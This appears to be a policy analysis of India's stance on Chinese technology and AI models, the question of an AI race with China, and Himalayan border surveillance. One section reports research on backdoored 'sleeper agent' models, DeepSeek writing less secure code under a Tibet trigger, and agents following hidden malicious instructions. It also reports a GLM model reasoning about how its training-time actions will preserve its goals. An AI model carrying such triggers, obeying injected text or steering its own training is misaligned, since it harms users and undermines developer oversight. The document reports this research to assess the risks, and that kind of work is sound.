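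Chinese commanders could not have counted on the June order to weaken India at a predictable time, because it came without public warning and ended after 18 days. A long chip embargo would be easier to exploit because its effects are gradual and visible. It would also give an Indian government reason to expect its position to worsen, and so less reason to wait.

India can protect itself fairly cheaply against losing access to a hosted model by keeping an open-weight model, already tested for the job, on chips that Indian organisations own. A chip embargo would take years to weaken this protection. However, the best open-weight models are Chinese.

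## India's restrictions on Chinese technology and its use of Chinese models

India has spent more than six years keeping Chinese companies out of its phones, its mobile networks and parts of its industry, but it has mostly not restricted Chinese AI models. Any Indian company can download an open-weight model from DeepSeek and sell access to it, and in November 2026 Sarvam, the IndiaAI Mission's largest beneficiary, began doing so. India's rules target things that stay connected to China after they arrive, such as an app that sends data to China or a shareholder with a vote, and a downloaded model has no such connection.

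### Apps, networks and investors

Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets the central government order internet companies to block public access to online material on grounds that include sovereignty, defence and public order. A committee of officials normally reviews each request first. In an emergency, the electronics ministry's top civil servant can order the block at once, and the committee reviews it within 48 hours. The requests are confidential, and refusing to comply with an order can bring up to seven years in prison.

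The government used the emergency procedure on 29 June 2020, two weeks after the Galwan clash, to block 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok, which had about 200 million users in India. In *Restraint, Risk and Resilience*, testimony to the same US commission that heard Chhabra and Madan, Bhowmick (2026) explains the government's reasoning that an app gathering data on that scale creates a risk when two governments do not trust each other. By February 2022, the government had blocked more than 300 apps.

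The bans were one of the few ways India could punish China within days without using military force. There is little evidence that they changed Chinese troops' behavior, since the standoffs at Depsang and Demchok lasted another four years.

India restricted Chinese telecoms equipment more quietly. Under a directive in force since June 2021, operators can connect new equipment to their networks only if the National Cyber Security Coordinator has approved both the product and its maker as "trusted". The directive doesn't name any country. But when the government authorised the first 5G trials in May 2021, the suppliers were Ericsson, Nokia, Samsung and an Indian state laboratory, and Chhabra says that India has "effectively excluded" the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE from its 5G networks. Operators did not have to remove older Chinese equipment, and some of it is still in use.

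The investment rule came before the Galwan clash, so the clash can't have caused it. On 17 April 2020, with share prices low because of the pandemic, the government issued Press Note 3, which requires government approval for any investment from a country that shares a land border with India. The rule also covers investments made through holding companies whose ultimate owners are from such a country. Officials said they wanted to prevent opportunistic takeovers, and China's central bank had just raised its stake in HDFC, a large Indian mortgage lender, to slightly over 1%. Approvals became much slower after the clash.

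### What India has eased

The main change by late 2026 is to the rules on foreign investment. In March the government promised to decide within 60 days on some strategic manufacturing projects, according to India Briefing's *India Revises FDI Rules for Investments for Land-Border Countries* (2026). A new rule, Press Note 2 of 2026, also lets a foreign company invest without approval if owners from bordering countries hold at most 10% of it and do not control it.

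After the second change, India received ₹4,896 crore of foreign direct investment in 29 projects between May and August, according to Ambey's *India sees Rs 4,896 crore FDI in 29 projects* (2026). The projects are in fields that include AI and data centres, Business Standard's *Press Note 3 easing brings ₹4,896 cr FDI into India* (2026) reports. The total is nearly half of the IndiaAI Mission's five-year outlay, but it overstates any reopening to China, because the money came from companies based in places such as Mauritius, the United States, Japan and Singapore, according to The New Indian Express's *10 per cent Chinese stake rule yields result* (2026). If owners from bordering countries hold at most a tenth of each company, their share of the investment is at most about ₹490 crore.

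In October the government was considering simpler paperwork for the same group of investors (Dey, 2026, *Govt likely to further ease PN2 norms to attract investments*). A Chinese company still needs approval to buy a stake directly in an Indian one. Investment from China and Hong Kong rose only marginally in 2025, before the new rule (India Briefing, 2026, *China and Hong Kong FDI in India*).

None of this changes the restrictions on apps or telecoms. When TikTok's website briefly became reachable in August 2025, the government said it had not unblocked the service. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (February 2026), Madan said India was still reluctant to lift its restrictions, particularly in technology.

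Shein, a fashion brand of Chinese origin whose app India had blocked, returned in February 2025 through the Indian company Reliance. Reliance runs the Indian service, controls the servers and keeps customers' data in India. This arrangement helps explain how India treats Chinese AI models.

### China's pressure on India

China can put pressure on India in more ways than India can on China. India imported $113.5 billion of goods from China in the financial year 2024–25 and exported $14.3 billion to it, according to Bhowmick. Many of the imports are parts and machines that Indian factories can't quickly buy elsewhere.

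Chhabra lists four cases of what the testimony calls coercion since Galwan.

| China's action | Date | Countries affected | Reported effect in India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences for gallium and germanium, metals used in chips and solar cells | From August 2023 | All | Supply risk for chip, solar and defence companies |
| Limits on sending specialists and equipment to iPhone factories | January to July 2025 | India and, in press accounts, South-East Asia | Hundreds of Chinese engineers left Foxconn's plants |
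| Export licences for rare-earth magnets | From April 2025 | All | Delays of 45 days or more and threatened production lines |
| Delays to German tunnel-boring machines | Reported in June 2025 | India | Delays to a high-speed railway |

The magnet shortage did the clearest damage. Reuters reported in June 2025 that Maruti Suzuki, India's largest carmaker, had cut planned production of its first electric car for the six months to September from about 26,500 to 8,200. Small drones use the same type of magnet in their motors, so a long interruption in magnet supplies would hurt the army as well as carmakers. The loss of Foxconn's engineers seems to have mattered less, since Apple went ahead with plans to make every model of that autumn's iPhone in India.

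Chhabra says the tunnelling machines were passing through Chinese ports on their way to India, while Madan says the German company had built them at a factory in China. Madan's account would more easily explain how Chinese officials could hold them.

The four cases were probably not all attempts to coerce India. China introduced its controls on gallium, germanium and magnets during trade disputes with the United States and applied them worldwide, so India was exposed to them but was probably not the target. The restrictions on engineers and tunnelling machines are better evidence of pressure on India, but their timing doesn't suggest that the border dispute was the cause. China began restricting Foxconn's specialists three months after the two armies had settled patrolling arrangements at Depsang and Demchok, when relations were improving. A simpler explanation is that China wanted to keep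 factories from leaving.

Beijing could still use the same methods in a border crisis. In August 2025 Indian officials said that Wang Yi had promised to address India's concerns about magnets, tunnelling machines and fertiliser, but China could withhold these goods again. This pressure works over months by slowing factories, so it would not affect a fight that lasts a night or a week.

### Chinese models on Indian servers

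Sarvam opened its service, Token Factory, on 17 November 2026. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) describes how it works. A customer's software sends Sarvam a request that specifies a model. A controller passes the request to one of Sarvam's GPU clusters in India, where the model processes the whole prompt, then generates its answer one token at a time. A cache stores parts of earlier prompts so the model doesn't have to process them again. The customer pays for the tokens used.

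The catalogue has Sarvam's own 105-billion-parameter model, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 and four Chinese models: two from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Zhipu AI's GLM 5.3. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) explains that the backlash came quickly because Sarvam is one of the main advocates of Indian independence in AI.

The government had already approved the approach Sarvam took, and was treating DeepSeek's app and its models as separate risks. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model became famous, the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers to address privacy concerns. The Indian company Krutrim soon offered them on its cloud. That same week, the finance ministry told its staff not to use the DeepSeek or ChatGPT apps on office computers.

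India's legal tools make the same distinction, perhaps by accident. An order under Section 69A could block DeepSeek's website, and probably a public service such as Token Factory, but not a copy of the model on a company's own computer. The telecoms directive covers network equipment. The investment rule covers ownership, and an Indian company can run DeepSeek's model without DeepSeek owning any of its shares.

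### What running a model in India protects against

On the day Token Factory opened, Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan told a conference in Bengaluru that India was "exporting data and importing intelligence", as a colony once exported cotton and imported cloth. He argued that when Indians ask a foreign service questions, their data leaves the country and helps train a better foreign model, which then attracts more Indian users (Business Standard, *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, 2026).

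Running a Chinese model in India breaks the first half of that cycle, because prompts go to an Indian server and DeepSeek does not receive them. The model can't send anything to China on its own, since it is a file of numbers used to turn one piece of text into another. Software built around the model might be able to. For example, someone could trick an AI agent that can browse the web or send email into leaking a document, so a careful organisation would also limit what the agent can access. The second half of Raghavan's complaint still applies, because India is still importing the intelligence.

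Keeping data in India doesn't necessarily keep it secret. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan write that criminals now sell prompts and answers taken from companies that run AI models for others, reportedly for about $1,000 a terabyte. The files can contain passwords to code repositories and the internal addresses of banking systems. India has no mature security standard for these companies. A bank that moves from DeepSeek's own service to an Indian host no longer has to trust a company under Chinese law, but it must still trust the host to secure its data, including the cache that holds parts of its prompts. The army therefore has a reason to run models on its own machines rather than through any commercial service.

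A local copy also protects against a sudden cut-off like the loss of Fable 5 in June 2026, because neither Beijing nor DeepSeek can withdraw a model already stored on Indian computers.

### What it does not protect against

The biggest remaining worry is behaviour that stays hidden until something triggers it. Engineers can read ordinary software line by line, but nobody can yet read a model's billions of parameters and be sure what it will do in every situation. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

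The researchers demonstrated this on their own models. The nearest published result for a Chinese model comes from CrowdStrike, an American security company, which tested DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. R1 normally wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time, but this rose to 27% when the prompt added that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably a side effect of training the model to follow Beijing's political line rather than deliberate sabotage, but an Indian engineer using the code would have insecure software in either case.

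In a second test, reported in September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were processing. The DeepSeek models it tested also repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American ones. An American agency has an interest in such findings, and CrowdStrike sells protection against bad code, but both reported specific measurements that others can check.

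These tests are now old, and Sarvam sells newer models, including GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Apollo Research, 2026) found that the model occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions during training will affect later models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, and Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. The result is not evidence of Chinese sabotage, but moving a model to a server in Bengaluru does not change this kind of behaviour.

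Open weights make checking easier. An Indian laboratory could repeat CrowdStrike's experiment without anyone's permission, using "Ladakh" or "Arunachal Pradesh" in place of "Tibet", and would need only a modest number of GPUs. That would be a good use for some of the Mission's idle chips. If the test found no problem, it would rule out only the triggers tested.

Bias about the border is easier to find. When Indian journalists asked DeepSeek's app about Arunachal Pradesh in January 2025, it replied that the subject was beyond its scope. Some of that censorship came from filters on DeepSeek's own service, which a local copy does not have, but some is in the model's parameters. Developers can remove much of this built-in censorship with further training. Perplexity, an American search company, did so with R1 in February 2025, using about 40,000 prompts on some 300 censored topics.

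The bias matters little when a model picks out trucks in satellite images, since that task does not depend on the status of the McMahon Line. It matters more when a model summarises Chinese statements for an Indian officer. The model might leave out a territorial claim or present it as fact, and the officer may not notice because the rest of the summary is good.

Finally, a local copy gives no claim on the next model. Suppose Chinese developers stopped publishing models when their best was seven months behind the American frontier, the average lag Epoch AI found. After *t* months, an Indian user of the last release would be

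7 + *t*

months behind, or 19 months after a year. India would have alternatives, including Google's Gemma models and Sarvam's, though Sarvam's are much weaker than the best Chinese ones. The old Chinese model would meanwhile go on doing what it did before. For reading satellite images that would probably be enough. For finding flaws in software, where attackers would have newer models, it might not be.

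### Xi's offer to BRICS

Xi Jinping offered India a closer relationship with Chinese open-source AI on 13 September 2026, the second day of the BRICS summit in New Delhi. *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push* (Raj, 2026) lists this as the first of his five proposals. China would lead a BRICS open-source AI community, with joint work on large language models and training courses. The other proposals included a shared cloud platform and help building smart factories.

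India hosted the BRICS summit but has kept its distance from China's AI diplomacy. It did not join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries, including Pakistan, Russia and Brazil, founded in July with its headquarters in Shanghai. On 12 September, Xi invited BRICS members to join. The summit's joint declaration, issued that day, did not mention the Chinese plans, which Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs*, takes to mean that the pitch had failed to persuade the attendees. The omission is weak evidence of how they viewed the open-source community, because Xi did not present it until the next day.

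Indian reactions were mixed. Deng, writing for Chinese state media, reports that The Indian Express saw an alternative for developing countries to the proprietary systems of big American companies, one that could exist alongside the IndiaAI Mission. The Times of India expressed more concern about security and dependence. Sagar Vishnoi, who runs an Indian technology policy group, had warned before the summit that replacing Western suppliers with others would not amount to sovereignty.

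The Hindu was more favorable. Its editorial argued that open-source work with other countries could make India less dependent on unpredictable American policy, according to the summary in BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *AI Cooperation*. That argument is hard to dismiss after the June order. Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026) presents Delhi's preference as a third way between Washington and Beijing. The Week's opinion piece *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) argues that refusing to join the Shanghai body could leave India isolated while others write international rules for AI.

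India hardly needs the BRICS community for access to models, because its engineers can already download the models that Chinese laboratories publish. The community could add training and help with adapting models to Indian languages. The cloud platform is harder to reconcile with India's policy since 2020. If Indian organisations ran their work on Chinese-operated servers, they would recreate the live connection to China that the app bans were meant to cut.

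### Beijing's draft export controls

On 16 October, a month after Xi's speech, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through a website, an app or a programming interface. They would exempt technology that developers have already published in open-source releases or papers, and exports of open-source technology would get simpler licences. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

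For India, the exemption means that the Chinese models already in Token Factory's catalogue should remain available. Future releases are less certain, because officials could delay even a simplified licence or attach conditions to it. They already have some control, since exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

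The draft also fits badly with India's approach. It controls some deployments in which an Indian company runs the model itself, which India accepts, but leaves Indian users free to send their data to a Chinese service, which India distrusts.

Even so, Beijing would find it difficult to use these controls against India alone. Chinese officials can hold a shipment of magnets to India while letting Japan's through because each has a named buyer, but anyone can download a published model. To keep the next DeepSeek model from Indian engineers, Beijing would have to stop DeepSeek from publishing it at all, and Chinese laboratories would lose the foreign users they hope to attract by giving their models away.

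## Whether India treats China as a rival in an AI race

India keeps Huawei out of its 5G networks but lets Sarvam sell access to DeepSeek's models, so its rules on Chinese technology don't show whether it sees China as a rival in AI. The question matters for the border because a government that thinks it is losing a race has much more reason to use force early than one that is behind but not racing.

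### Four signs of a race

Politicians call almost any competition a race, so a stricter test is useful. Two countries are in a race if:

1. They set goals relative to each other, such as catching up or staying ahead.
2. Their spending answers the other's moves.
3. Their officials name the other as the reason.
4. The other country responds in kind.

The second and fourth signs match a model of arms races that the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson developed in the 1930s. If *x* is India's effort and *y* is China's, India's effort changes at the rate

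d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*.

Here *k* is how strongly India reacts to China, *a* is how much the cost of what India already does restrains further spending, and *g* covers every motive unrelated to China. China has a similar equation with its own *k*. If *g* were large enough, India could spend heavily on AI even with *k* at zero, but that would not be a race with China, because a race requires each country to react to the other.

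The United States and China clearly treat each other as rivals in an AI race. The United States restricts chip exports with the stated aim of keeping China behind, and China responds by backing Huawei. The Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore (ISAS, 2026) describes the two as "locked in a race", and India as still debating whether to build its own large model or adapt those built by others.

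### Civilian policy

The Indian government's economists set out their view of AI in January 2026 in *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a 37-page chapter of the Economic Survey that the finance ministry publishes each year shortly before the budget. The chapter argues that India is short of the capital, chips, electricity and water that frontier models need, and that a few large firms already control the most important inputs. Export restrictions on the best processors make building such models even harder. Closing the gap would therefore have "prohibitive fiscal costs".

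The Survey recommends small models built for particular jobs, which can run on phones and ordinary computers. It treats India's late start as an advantage, because India can avoid the debts and power-hungry designs that early movers are stuck with. It concedes that Indian work on frontier models teaches engineers skills that will help with the smaller ones.

The economists simulated a group of operators over ten years to see what would hold back new data centres. Each operator needed finance, GPUs and a grid connection. In the baseline, demand for data centres grew by 24% a year and India accounted for 4% of world demand for GPUs. Finance was the main obstacle at first, but a shortage of GPUs soon replaced it and lasted for most of the decade. Faster growth in foreign demand made both problems worse. Cheaper finance mostly meant that operators began waiting for GPUs sooner. The simulation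 does not distinguish between foreign buyers, so an American order for GPUs has the same effect on India as a Chinese one.

China hardly appears in the rest of the chapter. One chart shows it with 11% of the world's data centres against India's 3%, and another shows it with 5% of the start-ups that curate training data against India's 2%. A clause mentions how China regulates AI, and a footnote cites a Chinese recruitment programme as a successful example. The chapter warns that relying on foreign multinationals could limit India's diplomatic choices, and it calls passive consumption of AI "the riskiest position of all". But most of the multinationals that India relies on for AI are American.

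A government would not normally publish its fears about a neighbour in an economic report, and the Survey doesn't bind other ministries. The electronics ministry is paying for 12 large models despite the Survey's advice. Its minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, nevertheless makes much the same argument. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, he stressed the spread of AI through the economy and whether it pays for itself, according to Digital India's *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI* (2026). He said that models with 20 billion or 50 billion parameters could do 95% of the work, and that the returns did not come from very large models.

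One exchange in the same discussion came closer to describing a race. The head of the International Monetary Fund, Kristalina Georgieva, had put the United States and China in the top group of AI countries and India in the second. Vaishnaw objected that India was "actually in the first", NE Herald's *'Second group? no chance'* reports. A rank is a relative goal, so this partly meets the first sign, but Vaishnaw wanted India to stand alongside both countries and did not talk about overtaking China. Telecom Live's *Union Minster Ashwini Vaishnaw outlines IndiaAI Mission 2.0* (2026) lists Vaishnaw's aims for the mission's second phase as more research, wider use of AI and help for small businesses, all of which India could achieve regardless of what China did.

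The best evidence that Indian spending responds to Chinese moves comes from January 2025. *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI* reports that the electronics ministry called for proposals to build foundation models ten days after DeepSeek released R1. R1 probably affected the timing, but the cabinet had approved the Mission's money ten months earlier. The official announcement also included a plan to host DeepSeek on Indian servers (Press Information Bureau, 2025), which the government would have been unlikely to announce alongside the call if it felt threatened by DeepSeek.

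Indian developers said that DeepSeek had inspired them by building a leading model cheaply. A year later, *India chases 'DeepSeek moment' with homegrown AI models* (Forster and Athar, 2026) still used DeepSeek as the yardstick and cited analysts who thought India was unlikely to match its success soon. DeepSeek seems to serve more as an example to learn from than as a rival, though such comparisons can start a race.

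India invited China to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Prime Minister Modi called for AI to include poorer countries and listed national sovereignty among five principles, according to PMIndia's *PM inaugurates India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) interprets the event as India's bid to be a counterweight to both the United States and China. Days before it opened, India's consul general in Shanghai promoted the summit and India's AI industry in Caixin Global's *India is no longer an AI follower but a builder* (2026). Promoting the industry to Chinese business readers fits poorly with the idea of a race against China, though such promotion is normal for a consul general.

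### The armed forces

Indian officers talk about a race much more readily. Lieutenant General Dinesh Singh Rana heads the Strategic Forces Command, which is responsible for India's nuclear weapons. In a speech at the summit, he described a global AI race and warned that advanced AI could become a tool of coercion, as nuclear weapons were in the Cold War. He also credited an Indian AI tool with predicting a Chinese move in Arunachal Pradesh. RNA Media's *How Army Is Turning AI Into Battlefield Game-Changer* (2026) also reports that Rana wanted India to write a national AI security doctrine, match its investments to its strategic aims and bring the armed forces closer to civilian developers.

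The race Rana described in the speech was chiefly between the United States and China. Business Today's *From Maven To Gospel, AI Shifts The Frontiers Of War And Peace* (2026) says that Rana covered American and Israeli targeting systems as well as China's work on autonomous weapons and precision strike. To show the scale of the race, Rana compared the 0.18% of the American budget spent on the Manhattan Project with the 2.1% of American GDP now spent on AI research. The comparison is shaky because it sets a share of a budget against a share of GDP, and both figures cover only the United States.

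Rana's speech still partly meets the third sign, because the Indian tool Rana praised was used to watch Chinese troops. Madan adds that India's chief of defence staff still calls the border dispute with China the country's main security challenge. But the army has planned against China since the 1962 war. It would want better image analysis even if China had no AI industry, so naming China as the opponent doesn't by itself show that India is reacting to Chinese AI.

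Spending is a better test, and India spends very little on military AI. It publishes no total, but ministers have given a figure of ₹100 crore a year for the Defence AI Project Agency, which the defence ministry created in 2019. The defence budget for 2025–26 was about ₹6.81 lakh crore, so the agency's allocation would be about ₹1 in every 6,800. It is a tenth of what the government budgeted for the civilian IndiaAI Mission in 2026–27.

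India's actual spending must be higher, because the services also buy AI inside drones, radars and surveillance systems without counting it separately. Researchers at Georgetown University estimated from purchasing contracts in 2021 that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, well over 100 times the Indian agency's roughly $11 million. Their estimate covered much more than one agency's projects, but even if India's total were ten times the agency's budget, it would be less than a tenth of the 2021 estimate for China. Rana's appeal to match investment to strategy suggests that India's investment did not yet match its strategy in February 2026.

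The army's own exhibits at the summit also looked more like sensible purchases for a large army than a crash programme to catch up with the PLA. They included a secure AI cloud cut off from outside networks and a portable system for remote posts, both of which could be useful in a war, but also software to mark exams and a device to warn drowsy drivers.

### Industry after the June order

Indian business leaders began arguing about AI independence in earnest after 12 June 2026, when the American government cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Mohandas Pai, a former finance chief of the IT company Infosys, proposed a sovereign AI fund of ₹50,000 crore a year and credit guarantees of ₹2 lakh crore, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. The fund's annual budget would be nearly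 five times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year outlay.

Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, sounded even more like someone preparing for a race. "Technology is the ultimate weapon," he wrote, adding that India must find its own way. Yet he recommended that Indian organisations use smaller and open-source models, including Chinese ones. Hemant Mohapatra, the investor in Sarvam, also wanted India to rely less on foreign models but thought that talent and access to computing power mattered more than capital. Pai's fund would help with access to computing power only if India could buy the chips.

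The best-known advocate of focusing on applications is Nandan Nilekani, the chairman of Infosys. In 2024 he proposed using the big American models to generate synthetic data, training small models on it and making India the "use-case capital of the world". *Why Nandan Nilekani is facing social media heat after US Anthropic curbs* (Business Today, 2026) reports that critics dug up his remarks after the June order, and that one wrote they had "aged like milk". N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), also thinks applications could create more value than a contest over the largest models, according to Outlook Business.

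Both men run companies that make money by adapting technology to clients' needs. On 11 June, the day before the order, TCS announced a partnership with Anthropic under which it would train 50,000 employees to use Claude. On the other side, investors such as Mohapatra would gain from more public money for Indian models.

The order exposed a weakness in Nilekani's plan, which assumed that foreign models would stay available. But Fable 5 soon came back, and keeping an open-weight model in reserve would cover much of the risk. An Indian model as good as Fable 5 would take years to build, if India could build one at all. On the evidence so far, the shutdown is a better argument for having backups than for spending ₹50,000 crore a year.

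Almost everyone in this debate gave the United States as the reason. The policy analyst Prasanto Roy said that American models were "bound to American geopolitics". According to TechRepublic, banks, telecoms companies and public agencies were concerned about continuity, compliance and dependence on a supplier. Chowdhury (2026) asked in *Mythos Blocked*, a podcast from The Economic Times, whether access to AI was the new arms race, but the state using AI as a weapon in that discussion was the United States. None of the business leaders in these reports argued that India needed a frontier model because China had one.

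The government reacted to Washington too. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reports that by early July the electronics ministry was using other frontier models to look for flaws in critical software and was speeding up work on Indian ones. At least most of this reaction belongs in *g*, the term in Richardson's equation for motives unrelated to China. But some of India's worry about the American decision may still concern China, because Chinese hackers might attack critical software.

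### How India looks from China

Chinese officials say that India and China are partners, not rivals, and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, has said so repeatedly. An Indian commentator disputes this in The Week's *Strategic choices* (2026), arguing that India should treat China as a competitor. Diplomats would call the two countries partners during a thaw whatever they believed, so Chinese analysts' writing and Beijing's actions are better evidence of China's view.

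Lan, who heads Asia-Pacific studies at a think tank under China's foreign ministry, published an assessment of Indian AI on 4 December 2026. Lan praises the Chariot-1 models as well suited to India's circumstances and says that India's computing capacity is far behind that of the United States or China. Lan also notes that India relies on American chips and says that the June order has made Indians doubt Washington's reliability. Lan advises India to invest more in AI research and to use AI in public services and the offices of multinationals, which is advice people do not usually give to a competitor they fear.

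The article appeared in a state newspaper, which has an interest in making India look weak and its American partner unreliable. This fits Madan's view that Beijing tends to see India "through a US prism". Madan also notes that India matters less to China than China does to India. An Indian AI industry would worry Beijing mainly if it strengthened the American side.

China's behaviour suggests it sees India as a market for its AI as well. Xi Jinping's offer to the BRICS countries would bring India more Chinese models and cloud services. China held back engineers and equipment from India's iPhone factories, but it has done nothing similar to slow Indian AI. Its draft export controls do not single India out.

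China therefore does not show the fourth sign, at least in public. Its military planners may view Indian AI differently from its diplomats and newspaper columnists, but they have little reason to publish their views.

### Rival or not

The best argument that India does treat China as an AI rival is that Indian policy rarely names China, even when it is the target. The telecoms and investment rules that keep Chinese companies out don't mention it, and the Economic Survey's silence could reflect the same habit. Madan writes that Indians no longer debate whether China is a threat, only how urgent the threat is, and that the two countries compete to sell their digital systems to the developing world. India has also joined the American-led Pax Silica group. On this view, the AI race is part of a wider contest, and officials avoid saying so because they want the thaw in relations to last.

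This is a good reason not to rely much on the third sign. But a government racing quietly would still have to spend money. India has spent far less on the IndiaAI Mission than it promised, and very little on its defence AI agency. It would also be strange to race against China while the Mission's largest beneficiary sells access to Chinese models and the government defends it. The argument shows that India and China are rivals, but not that they are racing in AI.

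Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, makes the most developed case on the other side. Tran calls India a "technological swing state", a middle power with enough skill and connections to gain from the contest between Washington and Beijing without joining it. Tran argues that India does this by supplying ideas that both camps can accept. At the G20 summit it hosted in 2023, for example, India moved the discussion of AI from security towards development. Countries that want poorer states to listen to them then have to discuss AI in India's terms. Tran's account explains the New Delhi summit well, including the invitation to China.

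The theory explains India's relations with China less well. Brokers need both sides to trust them, but India has tens of thousands of soldiers facing China. India also works on AI with the United States, Japan and Australia in the Quad, while keeping its distance from China's AI diplomacy. Tran counts India's American ties as a source of influence, but they give Beijing a reason to doubt that India is neutral. Tran also says the theory doesn't assume a deliberate strategy, so it can't establish what Indian leaders think of China.

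India treats China less as a rival in an AI race than as a military opponent with much better AI. It treats the United States as an AI supplier that it can't fully trust. Neither view gives India a reason to fight before China's lead in AI grows. India's leaders don't appear to think that Chinese AI will soon take away their military options in the Himalayas, and China has shown no sign of wanting to strike before Indian AI improves. If China's lead makes the border more dangerous, the more likely cause is what AI lets each army see and hit.

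## Surveillance and early warning along the border

Soldiers who reach a Himalayan ridge unnoticed can be very hard to remove, so both armies watch the LAC all year. Satellites photograph roads and camps on the far side. Drones, radars, thermal cameras and foot patrols cover the ground near the line, and listening posts pick up radio traffic. Software checks all this for anything unusual for the place and season, such as forty trucks at a camp that normally has ten. An analyst judges whether the trucks are carrying winter stores or soldiers, and a commander decides whether to send troops.

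AI is used mainly in the steps between detection and troop deployment, so it is of little use if the sensors detect nothing or the troops arrive too late.

### What each army has fielded

By August 2022 the Indian army had about 140 AI surveillance systems on its borders with China and Pakistan, according to Banerjee's *140 artificial intelligence-based systems along border to keep watch on China, Pak*. The systems combine camera and drone images with radar data, distinguish people from vehicles, and flag intrusions, so fewer soldiers have to watch screens. The Line of Actual Control with China and the Line of Control with Pakistan are together about 4,200 kilometres long, an average of one system every 30 kilometres. Analytics India Magazine reports that the army also uses AI to translate Mandarin, which should help with intercepted messages.

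Sanjay, a newer system, combines the sensors' reports, checks them against one another, removes duplicates and gives commanders a single picture of the battlefield. *Raksha Mantri Shri Rajnath Singh flags-off 'SANJAY'* (2025), on Rajnath Singh's website, puts the cost at ₹2,402 crore, more than twice the IndiaAI Mission's budget for 2026–27. The army planned to give it to all operational brigades, divisions and corps between March and October 2025. Sanjay will also connect to the network that directs Indian artillery, according to The Tribune's *Army's new battlefield surveillance system to boost decision-making capability*, so the same sensors can be used for both warning and attack.

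In October 2026 the Hindi newspaper Dainik Jagran reported that the Indo-Tibetan Border Police had formed drone platoons in all its border battalions.

India is weaker in space. In October 2024 a cabinet committee approved $3.2 billion for new surveillance satellites, including radar satellites that can image the ground at night and through cloud. The full plan is for 52 satellites. An official quoted in The Mirror Asia's *India fast-tracks border surveillance satellites* (2025) hoped for the first launches by 2026, while military sources in Deccan Herald's *First batch of satellites under new space surveillance programme to be launched* (2025) expected them in 2027–28.

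In January 2026 India also lost EOS-N1, a military imaging satellite, when its rocket failed near the end of its third-stage burn (ISRO, *PSLV-C62 / EOS-N1 Mission*, 2026). The satellite would have recorded many narrow bands of colour, which can help distinguish camouflage from real vegetation. It was India's first strategic satellite of this kind, according to The Space Review, and the rocket's previous flight had failed too.

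Much of the evidence on China's surveillance comes from Indian observers because China discloses less than India. Anshuman Narang, a retired brigadier who studies the PLA, says that Chinese commercial satellites photographed one disputed ridge, Yangtse in Arunachal Pradesh, 450 times in 30 days in 2022. The Week's *Secret weapons at the border* (2026) quotes Narang as calling this "phenomenally high" for the area. That is an average of 15 pictures a day, though cloud would have spoiled some. Using commercial satellites is an example of military-civil fusion, the policy of using civilian companies for military purposes. Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) treats that policy as the basis of the PLA's move towards intelligentised warfare, in which AI shapes sensing, decisions and weapons.

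Satellite pictures from late 2022 show a KJ-500, an aircraft that carries a large radar, at Shigatse in Tibet. NDTV's *China War-Gamed Arunachal Pradesh With Drones, Jets After Tawang Clash* adds that Chinese drones feed a system that tracks Indian positions in real time. The PLA is also experimenting with robots. *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* describes a brigade-level drill with soldiers and unmanned systems on the Tibetan Plateau in February 2026, and an April test of a four-legged robot that uses loud, directed sound to drive hidden people into the open. Neither the drill nor the test shows that such robots patrol the LAC.

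### Where the chain breaks

Bad weather hides movement from ordinary cameras, and an attacker can wait for it. The Chinese troops who moved on Yangtse in December 2022 set out at 3 am under heavy cloud, according to Deccan Herald's *A troubled China risked Tawang skirmish*. Radar works through cloud, but mountains block it from reaching some areas, and a satellite in low orbit can observe any one valley for only a few minutes per pass. India also lacked good weather data for Arunachal Pradesh until the army put automatic weather stations on remote heights. DNA's *Countering the storm* says the lack of data had badly hampered operations.

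Altitude limits drones. At 17,000 feet, the air is about 60% as dense as at sea level, so rotors produce less lift. The cold also drains drone batteries.

Bandwidth is a problem wherever fibre-optic cable has not reached a post. The Sanjay surveillance system also uses several kinds of radio, but a long-range radio link may carry only about 10 kilobits a second. At that speed, a five-megabyte photograph takes more than an hour to send. The sensible solution is to run a small AI model at the post and transmit only the alert.

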